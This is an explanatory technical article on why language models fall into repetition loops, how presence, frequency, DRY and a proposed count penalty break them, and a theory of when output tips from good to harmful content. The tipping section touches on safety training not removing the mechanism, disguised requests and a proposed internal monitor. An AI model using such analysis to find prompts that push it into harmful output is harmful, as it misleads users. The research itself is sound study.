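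The results are easier to read as log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, because probabilities near 100% are hard to tell apart. A probability of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, 99% has 4.6, and 99.9% has 6.9. The median token was already above the top-p threshold after one copy. After 200 copies, its log-odds were between 6 and 18, depending on the model, and most curves were still rising slowly.

A loop can still be escaped if even one position is weak, so whole sentences took longer to lock than individual tokens. It took between 5 and 71 copies, again depending on the model, for half of the sentences to reach 90% at every position. Chen and Wang also compared their lock conditions with the sampler's exact output on four of the models, at about 160,000 positions each, and found no disagreement.

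### Penalties that stop growing

A penalty of $d$ lowers the log-odds of the loop's token by exactly $d$, provided that its rivals carry no penalty. With top-p at 0.9, the position then stays locked as long as

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \ge 2.2$$

In the harbour example, several copies had raised the logit of "storm" to 8, which gives log-odds of about 4.6. The table shows the effect of subtracting a penalty from that logit before applying top-p at 0.9. The four alternatives have not appeared in the text, so they carry no penalty.

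| Penalty on "storm" | Probability of "storm" | Tokens that top-p keeps | Chance of leaving the loop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | storm | 0 |
| 1 | 97.2% | storm | 0 |
| 2 | 92.8% | storm | 0 |
| 3 | 82.6% | storm, ice | 11.9% |
| 4 | 63.6% | storm, ice, strike | 33.5% |

A penalty of 1 or 2 changes the probabilities but not the output. An operator who tried those settings would see the same loop and might conclude that the penalty was broken.

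This is generally what happens with a *bounded* penalty, one that can't exceed some maximum however long the loop runs. The penalty raises the probability threshold at which the loop locks. With top-p at 0.9, a maximum penalty of 1 raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, a maximum of 2 raises it to 0.985, and a maximum of 3 raises it to 0.9945. If the probability the model assigns to continuing the loop climbs past the new threshold, the penalty only delays locking by a few copies.

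Presence penalties are bounded, and so is the multiplicative repetition penalty as long as the logits are. A frequency penalty is bounded if it counts only recent text. With a strength of 0.5 and a 64-token window, the penalty in the harbour loop can reach at most 4, which leaves the position permanently locked if the probability of "storm" stays above 99.8%. In a loop with a 24-token unit, a token that occurs once per unit appears at most three times in the window, so its logit falls by at most 1.5.

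### Penalties that keep growing

A frequency penalty that counts over the whole text increases with every copy, so it should overtake any fixed preference. But it also applies to the competing words. If the strongest alternative to "storm" occurs just as often in the loop, the penalty lowers both words' scores equally and the gap between them doesn't change.

Only tokens that have not yet appeared are sure to escape the penalty. Chen and Wang therefore compare the loop's token with the combined probability of all unseen tokens, which they call $r^\circ$. With top-p, a position can remain locked only while

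$$\ln\frac{q}{r^\circ} - d \ge \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Equivalently, the penalty must exceed a *margin* of $\ln(q/r^\circ) - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. If the margin stays finite and the penalty grows without limit, the exit eventually opens. The chance of completing another copy then falls towards zero, and the loop ends with probability 1.

The largest margin that Chen and Wang measured was 37.6, on Qwen3-8B with top-p at 0.9. The unseen tokens together then had a probability of about 5 in a billion billion. A full-context frequency penalty of 0.5 adds at least 0.5 to the penalty with every copy, so the last possible lock comes at

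$$n = \frac{37.6}{0.5} = 75.2$$

From the 76th copy onwards, no position can be locked. That is about 600 tokens of repetition for the harbour sentence and about 1,800 for a 24-token unit. At a strength of 0.1, overcoming the same margin would take 376 copies, which is more than many length limits allow. These are worst cases, because the loop can end as soon as a single position opens, and the penalty on a word that occurs twice in each copy grows twice as fast.

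Chen and Wang compared the two kinds of penalty on real models. They took 150 repeated units per model and calculated how many would still be locked throughout the last ten copies measured. All the penalties in the table are combined with top-p at 0.9. Gemma-2-2B has its own column because bounded penalties worked much better on it than on the other ten models.

| Setting | Units still locked, ten models | Units still locked, Gemma-2-2B |
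|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, no truncation | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 alone | 88–100% | 71% |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 77–100% | 19% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, 64-token window | 56–99% | 15% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1, 64-token window | 31–99% | 7% |
| Frequency penalty, full context | 0% | 0% |
| DRY, 4,096-token window | 0–2% | 1% |

A stronger multiplicative penalty left at most 35% of units locked on any model, so a bounded penalty can work if its maximum is high enough. Every penalty in use is bounded because the context has a limit, so its success in practice depends on whether its maximum exceeds the margin in the loops that occur. The full-context frequency penalty exceeded the margin on every unit, although some units locked for a while before it grew large enough. Its effect on common words is still a drawback in long answers.

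### DRY's blind spot

DRY looks nearly perfect in that table, but most of the units were ordinary sentences. Sequence breakers, such as the line break and the colon, keep every match shorter than $g$, the longest run of tokens without a breaker in the repeated unit. With the default settings, the penalty can therefore never exceed

$$D_g = 0.8 \times 1.75^{\,g-3}$$

for $g$ of 3 or more, and it is zero for shorter runs. On text with many breakers, such as JSON, tables and dialogue, DRY is a bounded penalty.

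Chen and Wang tested the prediction by varying $g$ while keeping the words the same. They took the first 24 tokens of 40 sentences per model and inserted a colon after every 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24 tokens. They then counted how many of the units that locked under top-p alone still locked when DRY was added. The third column gives the log-odds at which the cap guarantees a lock.

| Tokens between colons | Largest possible DRY penalty | Log-odds that guarantee a lock | Units still locked under DRY |
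|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 249 of 407 (61%) |
| 8 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 1 of 415 (0.2%) |
| 12 | 123 | 125 | 0 of 412 |

The drop between six and eight matches the theory's prediction, since the models' median log-odds after 200 copies lay between 6 and 18. As a control, the researchers inserted semicolons, which are not breakers. Of the 2,843 units with semicolons that locked under top-p, none stayed locked under DRY. This shows that the colons themselves kept the loops locked under DRY, rather than the interruption of the sentence.

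Loops that models produced on their own showed the same pattern as the hand-planted copies, whose sentences had an unnatural colon after every sixth token. In four sets of runs on three models, with 1,780 generations per setting, the default samplers produced 233 loops. Of these, 110 had breaker-free runs of at most seven tokens, and 123 had longer runs or no breaker at all. Switching on DRY eliminated the second kind of loop and left the number of the first almost unchanged, at 109.

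With DRY, the number of loops with runs of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83, which suggests that some generations DRY steered out of a long-run loop fell into a short-run one.

Weidmann and colleagues, who developed DRY, report that it cuts repetition roughly in half, and they consider the breakers a benefit because removing them damages formatting. Both findings are consistent with the blind spot. The overall rate of repetition can fall by half while the rate for one type of loop barely changes. But loops are most common in structured output. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of generations on structured prompts and in none on prose prompts, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% and 7%, respectively.

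DRY is also limited by its window, which is 64 tokens by default, according to Debian's manual page. These experiments mostly avoided the limit by letting DRY look back 4,096 tokens. A match can't extend beyond the window, so with the default setting, a loop with a 60-token unit produces a match of at most four tokens and a penalty of at most 2.45, even if the loop contains no breakers. DRY doesn't penalize a loop whose unit is longer than the window. An operator who uses DRY with the default window therefore gets a much weaker control than the one in the experiments.

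### Counting copies

Breakers hide the length of a repeated stretch but not the number of times it has occurred. Chen and Wang therefore propose a *count term*. For each candidate token, the sampler counts the earlier places in the last 4,096 tokens where the same 24 tokens came directly before that candidate, ignoring breakers. Call this count $c$. If it is at least 2, the penalty is

$$d = 0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$$

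The candidate's penalty is 0.8 at a count of 2 and triples with each additional count, reaching 64.8 at a count of 6. The penalty also applies to breakers. In the combined sampler, which Chen and Wang call DRY-C, each token receives the larger of the DRY penalty and the count penalty.

In the harbour loop, 24 tokens are three full copies, so the count reaches 2 after the fifth copy. After the ninth, it is at least 6, and the penalty of 64.8 exceeds the largest measured margin of 37.6. The frequency penalty of 0.5 needed 76 copies to exceed the same margin, because the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the margin for a frequency penalty but only with the logarithm of the margin for the count term. The finite window also limits the count term, but with these settings its maximum is high enough for repeated units of up to 678 tokens.

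With DRY-C, none of the planted units stayed locked on any of the eleven models, whatever the spacing of the colons. Chen and Wang then built the count term into llama.cpp and had five models respond to 24 prompts for JSON, tables, logs, lists, dialogue and other structured text, 15 times each. They counted a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurred at least five times in a row and the repetitions together covered at least 60 tokens. Each response could run to 3,000 tokens. The totals for the default samplers are sums over the individual models.

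| Sampler | Generations with a loop, of 1,800 | Loops that ran to the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 |
| Default with DRY | 167 | 150 |
| Default with DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| Default with the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Loops still begin under DRY-C because the count term does nothing until several copies exist, but they end soon afterwards. They lasted a median of six copies on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama-3.1-8B, so many stopped at about the point where the detector first counted them as loops. On Qwen3-4B, the share of generated tokens inside loops fell from 12.4% by default to 6.9% with DRY and 0.2% with DRY-C. The researchers tried the count term alone because DRY's original term lowers accuracy on mathematics problems and obstructs copying that the user requested.

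A model can leave a verbatim loop without returning to good text. In the mathematics, a loop ends at the first token that differs from the previous copy, so the model can then write almost the same line again, as it did in some generations. On Qwen3-4B, the share of generations that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% with DRY to 12.2% with DRY-C. The share with either kind of repetition still fell, from 21.1% to 14.4%. The count term therefore reduced repetition overall, but by much less than the table of verbatim loops would suggest.

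### Long loops without a lock

Locks account for fewer of the endless loops than the theory might suggest. Chen and Wang ran the structured prompts at a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, so no position could lock. Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 generations, compared with 59 under its default sampler, which uses the same temperature. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 40, compared with 54 under its default sampler. At a temperature of 1, again without truncation, the counts fell to 24 for Qwen and 0 for Llama. On these prompts, the low temperature seems to have prolonged loops more than truncation did.

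The probability that a loop reaches the length limit is the product of its probabilities of continuing through each copy. After 200 copies of a sentence, with full sampling at temperature 1, the median chance of leaving during the next copy was about 10% on Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.016% on Qwen3-8B. A 3,000-token limit leaves room for 125 copies of a 24-token unit. If the chance of leaving stayed at 0.016% per copy, the loop would reach the limit 98% of the time, even though leaving was possible at every step. At 10% per copy, it would reach the limit about twice in a million attempts. To end loops under a fixed length limit, a penalty must therefore make leaving both possible and reasonably likely before the limit is reached.

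The theorems hold for models of any size because they follow from the definitions of the samplers. The lock shares and loop counts are less general because they come from a single preprint and from small models with openly available weights. Chen and Wang disclose that Anthropic's Claude helped draft the proofs, code and text, and say they checked all of it. They ran their largest model, Qwen3.6-35B, on only one set of prompts and without the count term. It looped in 4.5% of generations under its default sampler, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3-4B. DRY reduced the larger model's nine loops to four, all of which had breaker-free runs of six tokens or fewer.

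## A theory of sudden shifts from good to bad output

The mathematics of loops relies on knowing the next token in advance, which is not possible for a shift in meaning because a false answer can be worded in many ways. Johnson and Huo therefore represent whole classes of content, rather than individual words, as vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to encode text. They argue that acceptable and undesirable content compete inside the attention mechanism, and that a short formula predicts when the undesirable content will overtake the acceptable content.

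The theory began with *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), which covers repetition and bias in a single attention head. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) then gave the first version of the formula. Johnson and Huo (2026) published the single-head account in *PNAS Nexus* as *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*.

### How bad content overtakes good

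The theory sorts content into four types. If the subject is the shape of the Earth, A is neutral content such as the question "Is the Earth flat?", B is desirable content such as "The Earth is round", and D is undesirable content such as "The Earth is flat". C is anything else. Each type has one vector, which in the tests is the average of several sample phrases.

The theory compares two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. The dot product is large when the vectors point in similar directions, and it also grows with their lengths.

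A basic attention head computes the dot product of the last item in the text with every item so far. Softmax turns these products into weights that add up to 1, which the head uses to average the items' vectors. Johnson and Huo call this average, **c**, the model's compass needle. In their simplified head, the next output is B if **c**·**B** is larger than **c**·**D**, and D otherwise.

Suppose that the prompt is just A, so that **c** starts out equal to **A**. There are three possible outcomes:

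- If **A**·**D** exceeds **A**·**B**, the first output is already D.
- If **A**·**B** is larger and **B**·**B** exceeds **B**·**D**, the output starts with B and every further B reinforces it. B is then a stable attractor and the output never tips.
- If **A**·**B** is larger but **B**·**D** exceeds **B**·**B**, the output starts with B but each B pulls the needle closer to D. The prompt holds the output on B for a while, but its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows. Eventually D overtakes.

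After a tip, the output stays bad if **D**·**D** exceeds **D**·**B**, because each D then favours another.

A delayed tip requires **B**·**D** to exceed **B**·**B**. No vector is closer in direction to **B** than **B** itself, so this can happen only if **D** is longer than **B**. A delayed tip therefore depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as on what they represent.

### The formula for the tipping point

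The single-head formula takes only a few lines to derive. After $n$ outputs of B, the last item in the text is a B. Before rescaling, the head therefore gives each item $\mathbf{P}_i$ of the original conversation a weight of $e^{\mathbf{P}_i\cdot\mathbf{B}}$, and each generated B a weight of $e^{\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}}$. D overtakes B when

$$\sum_i e^{\mathbf{P}_i\cdot\mathbf{B}}\,\mathbf{P}_i\cdot(\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{B}) + n\,e^{\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}}\,\mathbf{B}\cdot(\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{B}) > 0$$

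Solving for $n$ gives the number of B outputs before the first D. For any item $\mathbf{X}$, let $g(\mathbf{X}) = \mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{B} - \mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{D}$ measure how far it leans towards B rather than D, and let $w(\mathbf{X}) = \exp(\mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{B}/T_{\text{eff}})$ be the weight that a newly generated B gives it. The formula that Johnson and Huo present in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* is then

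$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i w(\mathbf{P}_i)\,g(\mathbf{P}_i)}{-\,w(\mathbf{B})\,g(\mathbf{B})}$$

The numerator adds up the influence of the conversation so far, with items that lean towards B raising the total and items that lean towards D lowering it. The denominator is the push towards D from each new B. The formula for a delayed tip applies when this push is positive. The result is rounded up to a whole number, and a negative result means D comes first.

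The effective temperature $T_{\text{eff}}$ stands for the fixed scaling that a transformer applies to dot products in attention, not the sampling temperature that an operator sets.

Each B already in the prompt lowers $n^*$ by exactly 1, so good content in the prompt brings a delayed tip closer, where one is possible at all. Johnson and Huo call the tipping point "hard-wired" because everything on the right-hand side of the equation for $n^*$ is fixed before the response begins. This holds only without random sampling, which can produce a D earlier or later.

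### A worked example

Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with **A** = (0.4, −0.3), **B** = (0.8, 0) and **D** = (0.9, 0.5). The conversation so far is A, C, C, A, and they try two versions of C. They set $T_{\text{eff}}$ to 1 in the table.

| Item | Dot product with B | Dot product with D | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.11 × e^0.32 = 0.1515 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.12 × e^0.16 = −0.1408 |
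| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.12 × e^−0.16 = 0.1023 |
| B (denominator) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.08 × e^0.64 = 0.1517 |

With C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the two As and two Cs almost cancel:

$$n^* = \frac{2(0.1515) - 2(0.1408)}{0.1517} \approx 0.14$$

This rounds up to 1, so the output is one B followed by D. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), which leans away from D,

$$n^* = \frac{2(0.1515) + 2(0.1023)}{0.1517} \approx 3.3$$

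This rounds up to 4. If C were unrelated to both B and D, the answer would be 2. The same question can therefore lead to an early or a late tip depending on what came before it. Johnson and Huo apply this to politeness, arguing that "please" and "thank you" should make almost no difference if they are nearly perpendicular to both good and bad content.

Running the head step by step gives the same result. The next table shows how B's lead over D shrinks in the second case.

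| Number of Bs generated | Lead of B over D | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.114 | B |
| 1 | 0.056 | B |
| 2 | 0.025 | B |
| 3 | 0.005 | B |
| 4 | −0.008 | D |

These calculations allow only B and D as outputs. If the head could also output A, it would begin the second case with two more As, which would lengthen the run of Bs from four to six. Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* describes a similar example with two tips, from A to B and then from B to D, and applies the formula to each pair in turn.

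### From one head to a full model

The formula is exact only for a basic attention head. A real model has many heads per layer and many layers, along with components that rescale and transform the vectors between them. Huo and Johnson therefore derived a threshold for a simplified model with any number of layers. Let $s$ be the share of the original prompt that survives in the vector at the last position. For a prompt A, and with $g$ defined as before, the output tips when $s$ falls to

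$$s^* = \frac{-\,g(\mathbf{B})}{g(\mathbf{A}) - g(\mathbf{B})}$$

With the vectors above, $s^*$ is 42%. In this simplified model, extra layers delay the tip because each one adds some of the prompt back in. When attention concentrates on very few items, the delay levels off after a few layers.

Other components also change the timing. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, passed their example vectors through a full transformer layer with 50 different sets of random weights. Every run tipped within 12 steps, at step 5.1 on average, while attention alone tipped at step 4. Adding only the connection that carries each vector past attention moved the tip to step 2. Tipping therefore still occurs with the extra components in a small artificial system, but a trained model could have a very different $n^*$ from the one the single-head formula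 gives.

They also followed the competition through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. On the flat-Earth prompt, the early layers leaned slightly towards B. The lean then reversed and grew to 405 times its early size. On three contested prompts it grew between 327-fold and 405-fold, compared with 25-fold for "What is the capital of France?". Vectors tend to get longer as they pass through a model, and this alone inflates dot products, so the difference from the France question is more informative than the factor of 405. That difference suggests that the model builds the contrast between good and bad answers in its later layers, but this analysis doesn't test when a response will tip.

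### How well the predictions hold up

The February 2026 test used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three contested prompts: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?". For each subject, Johnson and Huo represented B and D by six phrases each and took the vectors from the model's second-to-last layer. They then checked whether the formula predicted the *timing class*, that is, whether the output would be bad immediately or only after some good content.

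The formula was right in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. In most of the combinations the output was bad from the start, so they don't test whether the theory can predict a shift from good to bad.

In their July 2026 paper, Huo and Johnson report 19 correct predictions out of 21. The three extra cases come from giving the same prompts to Pythia-12B. They compare this score with coin-flipping, which would do as well only about once in 9,000 attempts. But coin-flipping is a weak baseline when most cases fall into one class. In the smaller test, always making the same prediction was right 72% of the time, and a guess with that success rate would get 19 or more correct about 4% of the time. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but the cases share three prompts, and several of the models come from the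 same families. Huo and Johnson acknowledge both the unbalanced classes and the dependence between cases.

A more serious weakness is how the paper defines an observed tip. It predicts immediate tipping if, after the model adds one token to the prompt, the resulting vector has a larger dot product with **D** than with **B**. For the token-level outcome, it lets the model continue and records the first step at which the same inequality holds. A case predicted to tip immediately therefore counts as immediate by definition, whatever the text contains, so the token-level score mostly compares the inequality with itself.

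Their check on whole sentences is more informative. They had the six smaller models write 300 tokens for each prompt and Anthropic's Claude label each of the 704 sentences as good or bad. Human labels agreed with Claude's in every case. The sentence labels matched the token-level result in 16 of 18 cases, and both mismatches involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector is similar to D although its meaning is B.

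Even here, "bad" included off-topic and degenerate sentences as well as false or harmful ones. Small models of this kind often go off topic, and an irrelevant first sentence counts as immediate tipping, although it is a different failure from an accurate answer that turns dangerous.

The measurements are also uncertain. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases behind each vector, many of the confidence intervals for the lean towards B or D included zero. They rely instead on agreement between models. All six models leaned towards D on the Earth and vaccine prompts, which leaves little variation for the formula to explain on two of the three prompts. Johnson and Huo also keep the vectors' original lengths, whereas GPT-2 normalises lengths before each block of layers. Since a delayed tip requires a longer **D**, it is unclear how much of the measured effect would reach the next block.

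In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) independently tested the underlying analogy between attention and interacting spins in physics. They extracted the weights that determine attention in GPT-2, derived an energy function for every head, and used it to predict which token should dominate in a given context. When they switched off the heads that best matched the theory, the output probabilities shifted as expected. They call this the first strong empirical evidence for the analogy. The results support the claim that dot products in attention influence which token comes next, but the study didn't test $n^*$ or whether a long response will turn from good to bad.

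### What training can change

The inequality between **B**·**D** and **B**·**B** makes precise Johnson and Huo's claim that training can suppress tipping without ruling it out. Training can move the vectors until **B**·**D** no longer exceeds **B**·**B**, and if the prompt also favours B at the start, the output never tips. A different prompt may restore the inequality, because the model still compares vectors by dot products. In their later paper, Johnson and Huo add that GPT-2 tips without safety training and that commercial models still produce harmful output after it. They infer that safety training changes the mechanism but does not remove it.

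Within the theory, tipping returns if some prompt restores the inequality, but we can infer little about risk from this. The argument doesn't show that many such prompts exist, or that users are likely to write them. The claim would be true of a post-trained model that tips on one prompt in ten and of one that tips on one in ten million. It would also apply to harmless facts, since the same dot products underlie the answer to "What is the capital of France?", and nobody concludes that training can't make a model name Paris reliably.

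Failures before and after safety training may also have different mechanisms. A base model such as GPT-2 may output the claim that the Earth is flat because it is a poor source of facts. A commercial chatbot may give harmful advice because a user has disguised the request, or because its training covered that subject badly. Johnson and Huo cite a study of harmful answers from ChatGPT-4o, but they couldn't measure the vectors inside that model, so the study is evidence of the behaviour but not of its cause.

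The seven models in the timing tests are all base models, without chatbot training. A better test would give the same large, representative set of prompts to the base and post-trained versions of an open model. Researchers could then measure how often the inequality holds and how often the text turns bad in each version. If the inequality became rare after post-training but still predicted the remaining failures, the theory would have practical value for post-trained models. If failures continued where the inequality didn't hold, another mechanism would have to explain them.

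One measurement suggests that safety training could act directly on the competition between B and D. On Pythia-12B, Johnson and Huo compared the direction from B to D with a *refusal direction*, a direction in the model's internal state associated with declining a request. The cosine between them (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones) was 0.04 on the France question and between 0.38 and 0.65 on the contested subjects. They stress that the two directions are not the same, but because the directions overlap, training that moves a model along the refusal direction would probably also shift the balance between B and D.

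### What penalties would do to the first bad token

Johnson and Huo do not discuss repetition penalties in the main texts of these papers, so the effect on tipping has to be inferred. Penalties probably do not prevent it, because the first undesirable statement in a response is usually neither a reused word nor a copy of earlier text, so they do not penalise D at the moment of tipping.

A repetition penalty might prevent a false statement by accident. Hugging Face's penalty also counts words in the prompt, so after "Is the Earth flat?" it would make "flat" less likely. This might prevent "The Earth is flat", but it would equally obstruct "The Earth is not flat", because the penalty doesn't depend on which sentence is true.

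Penalties could even make the output tip sooner, because they lower the scores of good content that has already appeared. In the second worked example, B leads D by only 0.056 after one B. Subtracting a presence penalty of 0.1 from B's score would put D ahead, so the output would tip after one B instead of four. Once D had appeared, it would carry the same penalty, the two penalties would cancel, and D would stay ahead.

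This calculation treats B as a single token, whereas a real penalty acts on words. A model that can't easily repeat "The Earth is round" might switch to "Our planet is a sphere", which is still B. The risk should be greatest when the good content repeats verbatim, as in one of Johnson and Huo's GPT-2 examples, where the model repeats one phrase and then starts repeating another. The scores in the toy example are also far smaller than a real model's logits, so the value of 0.1 has no practical meaning. An experiment would be needed to find out whether ordinary penalty settings make tipping more or less frequent. It could run the same prompts with the penalty on and off and judge the meaning of every sentence.

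After output tips from good to bad, a repetition penalty can break up a bad phrase that repeats verbatim. The penalty then favours different words, but these may express the same false claim. If the response used B's vocabulary earlier, the penalty applies to those words too. The calculation does not direct the model back to a correct answer.

Raising the temperature is not a reliable remedy either. Johnson and Huo tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on a flat-Earth prompt at eleven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.1. The output was varied at 0.2, settled into a fixed pattern at 0.3 and 0.4, and became noisy at 0.5. The test covered only one subject, and it measured repeated wording more than shifts in meaning because they grouped sentences by shared strings of characters.

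Johnson and Huo propose remedies that act directly on the competition between candidates. One, *gap cooling*, widens the gap between the two leading candidates when they come too close. Johnson and Huo report that it improved performance on a simple GPT-2 benchmark. Unlike a repetition penalty, it can act before the first D appears. But it favours whichever candidate is ahead, so starting it after D had taken the lead would entrench the bad output.

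Another is to monitor $n^*$ during generation and add content that leans away from D when the predicted tip comes too close, as the second version of C does in the worked example. The calculation needs only a few dot products per token, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have. Someone also has to define good and bad content in advance for each subject. For a medical assistant, Johnson and Huo suggest clinical guidelines for B and documented misdiagnoses for D. Negation would be a problem for such a monitor, because a correct warning that a treatment does not work could look like the false claim that it does.

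## Experiments on what penalties achieve and what they cost

The lock conditions show whether a penalty can end a loop, but not how often it improves real output or how much good text it spoils. Several research groups have measured these effects by running the same prompts with and without a penalty. They agree that penalties reduce repetition but disagree about how much harm the penalties do, and less repetition doesn't always mean a better answer.

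### How much each penalty reduces copying

In the broadest comparison, Weidmann and colleagues gave 168 test prompts to three chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. This produced 16,566 outputs of up to 256 tokens. Some prompts called for long dialogues or story continuations, which invite loops, and others for tables, refrains or exact quotations, which require legitimate repetition. All the runs used temperature 1 without truncation.

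The main measure is the share of generation steps that extend a copy. A token counts if the four tokens before it appeared earlier in the same order, followed by the same token. A second, stricter version requires eight matching tokens.

| Control | Steps extending a copy of 4 or more tokens | Steps extending a copy of 8 or more tokens | Average loop-free length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 6.9% | 100 |
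| Placebo | 12.1% | 6.9% | 88 |
| Presence penalty of 0.5 | 11.2% | 6.4% | 99 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 135 |
| Repetition penalty, average of 1.1 and 1.2 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 137 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% | 107 |
| No-repeat blocking of 4-token sequences | 4.3% | 0% | 102 |

DRY cut the main measure by 47%, more than any control except the outright ban. The placebo penalised randomly chosen tokens as often as DRY intervened and had almost no effect, which rules out that any disturbance of the logits would have had the same effect as DRY. DRY's advantage is larger for long copies, as expected from its formula.

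The measure favours DRY, however, because it counts exactly the event that DRY penalises. It also counts harmless copies, such as a second mention of "the Royal Society of Chemistry", so a rate of 12.4% doesn't mean that an eighth of the text was looping. The repetition and frequency penalties did better than DRY on loop-free length.

The older penalties may also have performed worse because of their settings. Weidmann and colleagues tuned every method on separate prompts to minimise copying while keeping the text sufficiently varied. They considered presence and frequency penalties of up to 1.5 but used 0.5 for both. A stronger penalty would normally reduce copying and increase variety, so this tuning should have led to higher values. The table therefore compares DRY with moderate penalties, not with the strongest ones an operator could choose.

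Less random sampling made copying more common, but DRY still reduced it. On the two smaller models, a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9 raised the copying rate without DRY from 10.6% to 13.6%. Adding DRY to the same sampler lowered it to 7.9%. DRY also roughly halved the rate on compressed models, from 8.8% to 4.2% at 70 billion parameters and from 7.6% to 3.9% at 120 billion.

Weidmann and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 600 pairs of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter model. DRY beat the uncontrolled model at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons, tied in 45% and lost in 7%. The annotators saw no clear difference between the two in fluency or formatting. Against a repetition penalty of 1.15, DRY won on formatting in 64% of comparisons and lost in 8%. Annotators complained that the repetition penalty broke bulleted lists and caused errors in speakers' names. They did not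 judge whether the answers were correct.

Most outputs had little repetition to remove. Across 2,988 matched pairs, DRY reduced copying in 38% and noticeably increased it in 4%. An operator who leaves DRY on therefore applies it to many answers that don't need it, and its effect on those answers matters as much as its effect on loops.

### Greedy decoding for reasoning models

Reasoning models are especially prone to loops at low temperatures. Ginart and colleagues note that users of two open reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid looping. This rules out greedy decoding, which some operators want because it makes errors easier to reproduce.

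Ginart and colleagues report that the LZ penalty, which adjusts scores according to how compressible each continuation is, let open reasoning models use greedy decoding without degenerate repetition or loss of capability. With the standard frequency and repetition penalties, up to 4% or more of outputs still degenerated into repetition.

If a researcher generates 1,000 outputs and finds no loops, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Neither Weidmann and colleagues nor Chen and Wang included the LZ penalty in their comparisons, so neither group has tested its advantage over the older penalties.

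Greedy decoding without a penalty can loop far more often than 4% of the time. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Between 50% and 61% of the greedy attempts ended in a loop. A sampler that draws only from tokens whose logits lie within one standard deviation of the highest cut this to between 3% and 21%, depending on the test and temperature, and raised the share of problems solved by 9 to 16 percentage points. A little randomness can therefore prevent many loops without a penalty, so the LZ penalty is most useful to an operator who can't accept that randomness.

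### Fewer loops without better writing

Roush and colleagues also tested whether removing loops improves a long text. Four of the five researchers who ran the DRY evaluation worked on this study, so they had no obvious reason to want DRY to look weak.

In one experiment, eight models with up to 120 billion parameters were asked to write novels from eight premises. The end token was disabled, so every model had to continue for 16,000 tokens. The outputs were then checked for *terminal loops*, in which most of the remaining text consists of repeated 32-token sequences. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1,500-token sections from 1 to 10.

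At temperature 1, without a penalty, between 95% and 100% of the texts ended in a loop under each of five truncation rules, including top-p and min-p. The DRY penalty reduced this to between 27% and 38%. Average quality started between 3.0 and 3.3 and rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. At higher temperatures, DRY changed average quality by at most 0.2 points in either direction.

Each of these averages comes from only about 64 texts. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that even 80 would be too few to detect a difference of a few tenths of a point, so DRY might have improved or worsened the writing slightly, but a large improvement is unlikely. The study had no human readers, who might have valued something the judge missed.

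In this experiment, looping was partly a symptom of the models' inability to sustain a novel. Without a penalty, texts from a slightly larger group of ten models scored about 5 points at the start and about 2.5 at the end under every truncation rule at temperature 1. DRY can make a model less likely to repeat a sentence, but it doesn't help the model develop a plot, so what the model writes instead may be just as empty.

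Raising the temperature shows even more clearly why a low loop rate can mislead. The table gives the results for top-p at 0.9.

| Temperature and control | Texts ending in a loop | Average quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no penalty | 95% | 3.2 |
| 1, DRY | 38% | 3.4 |
| 1.5, no penalty | 6% | 1.3 |
| 2, no penalty | 0% | 1.0 |

At temperature 2, the loops disappeared because the text had become incoherent. An operator who monitored only repetition would choose this setting, even though it was the worst in the table.

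Forcing a model to keep writing is an artificial test. When Roush and colleagues let the models stop and then asked them to continue, the loop rate for top-p at temperature 1 fell to 50%, and the last section scored 4.2 instead of 2.5. They didn't report how DRY affected quality in this setting.

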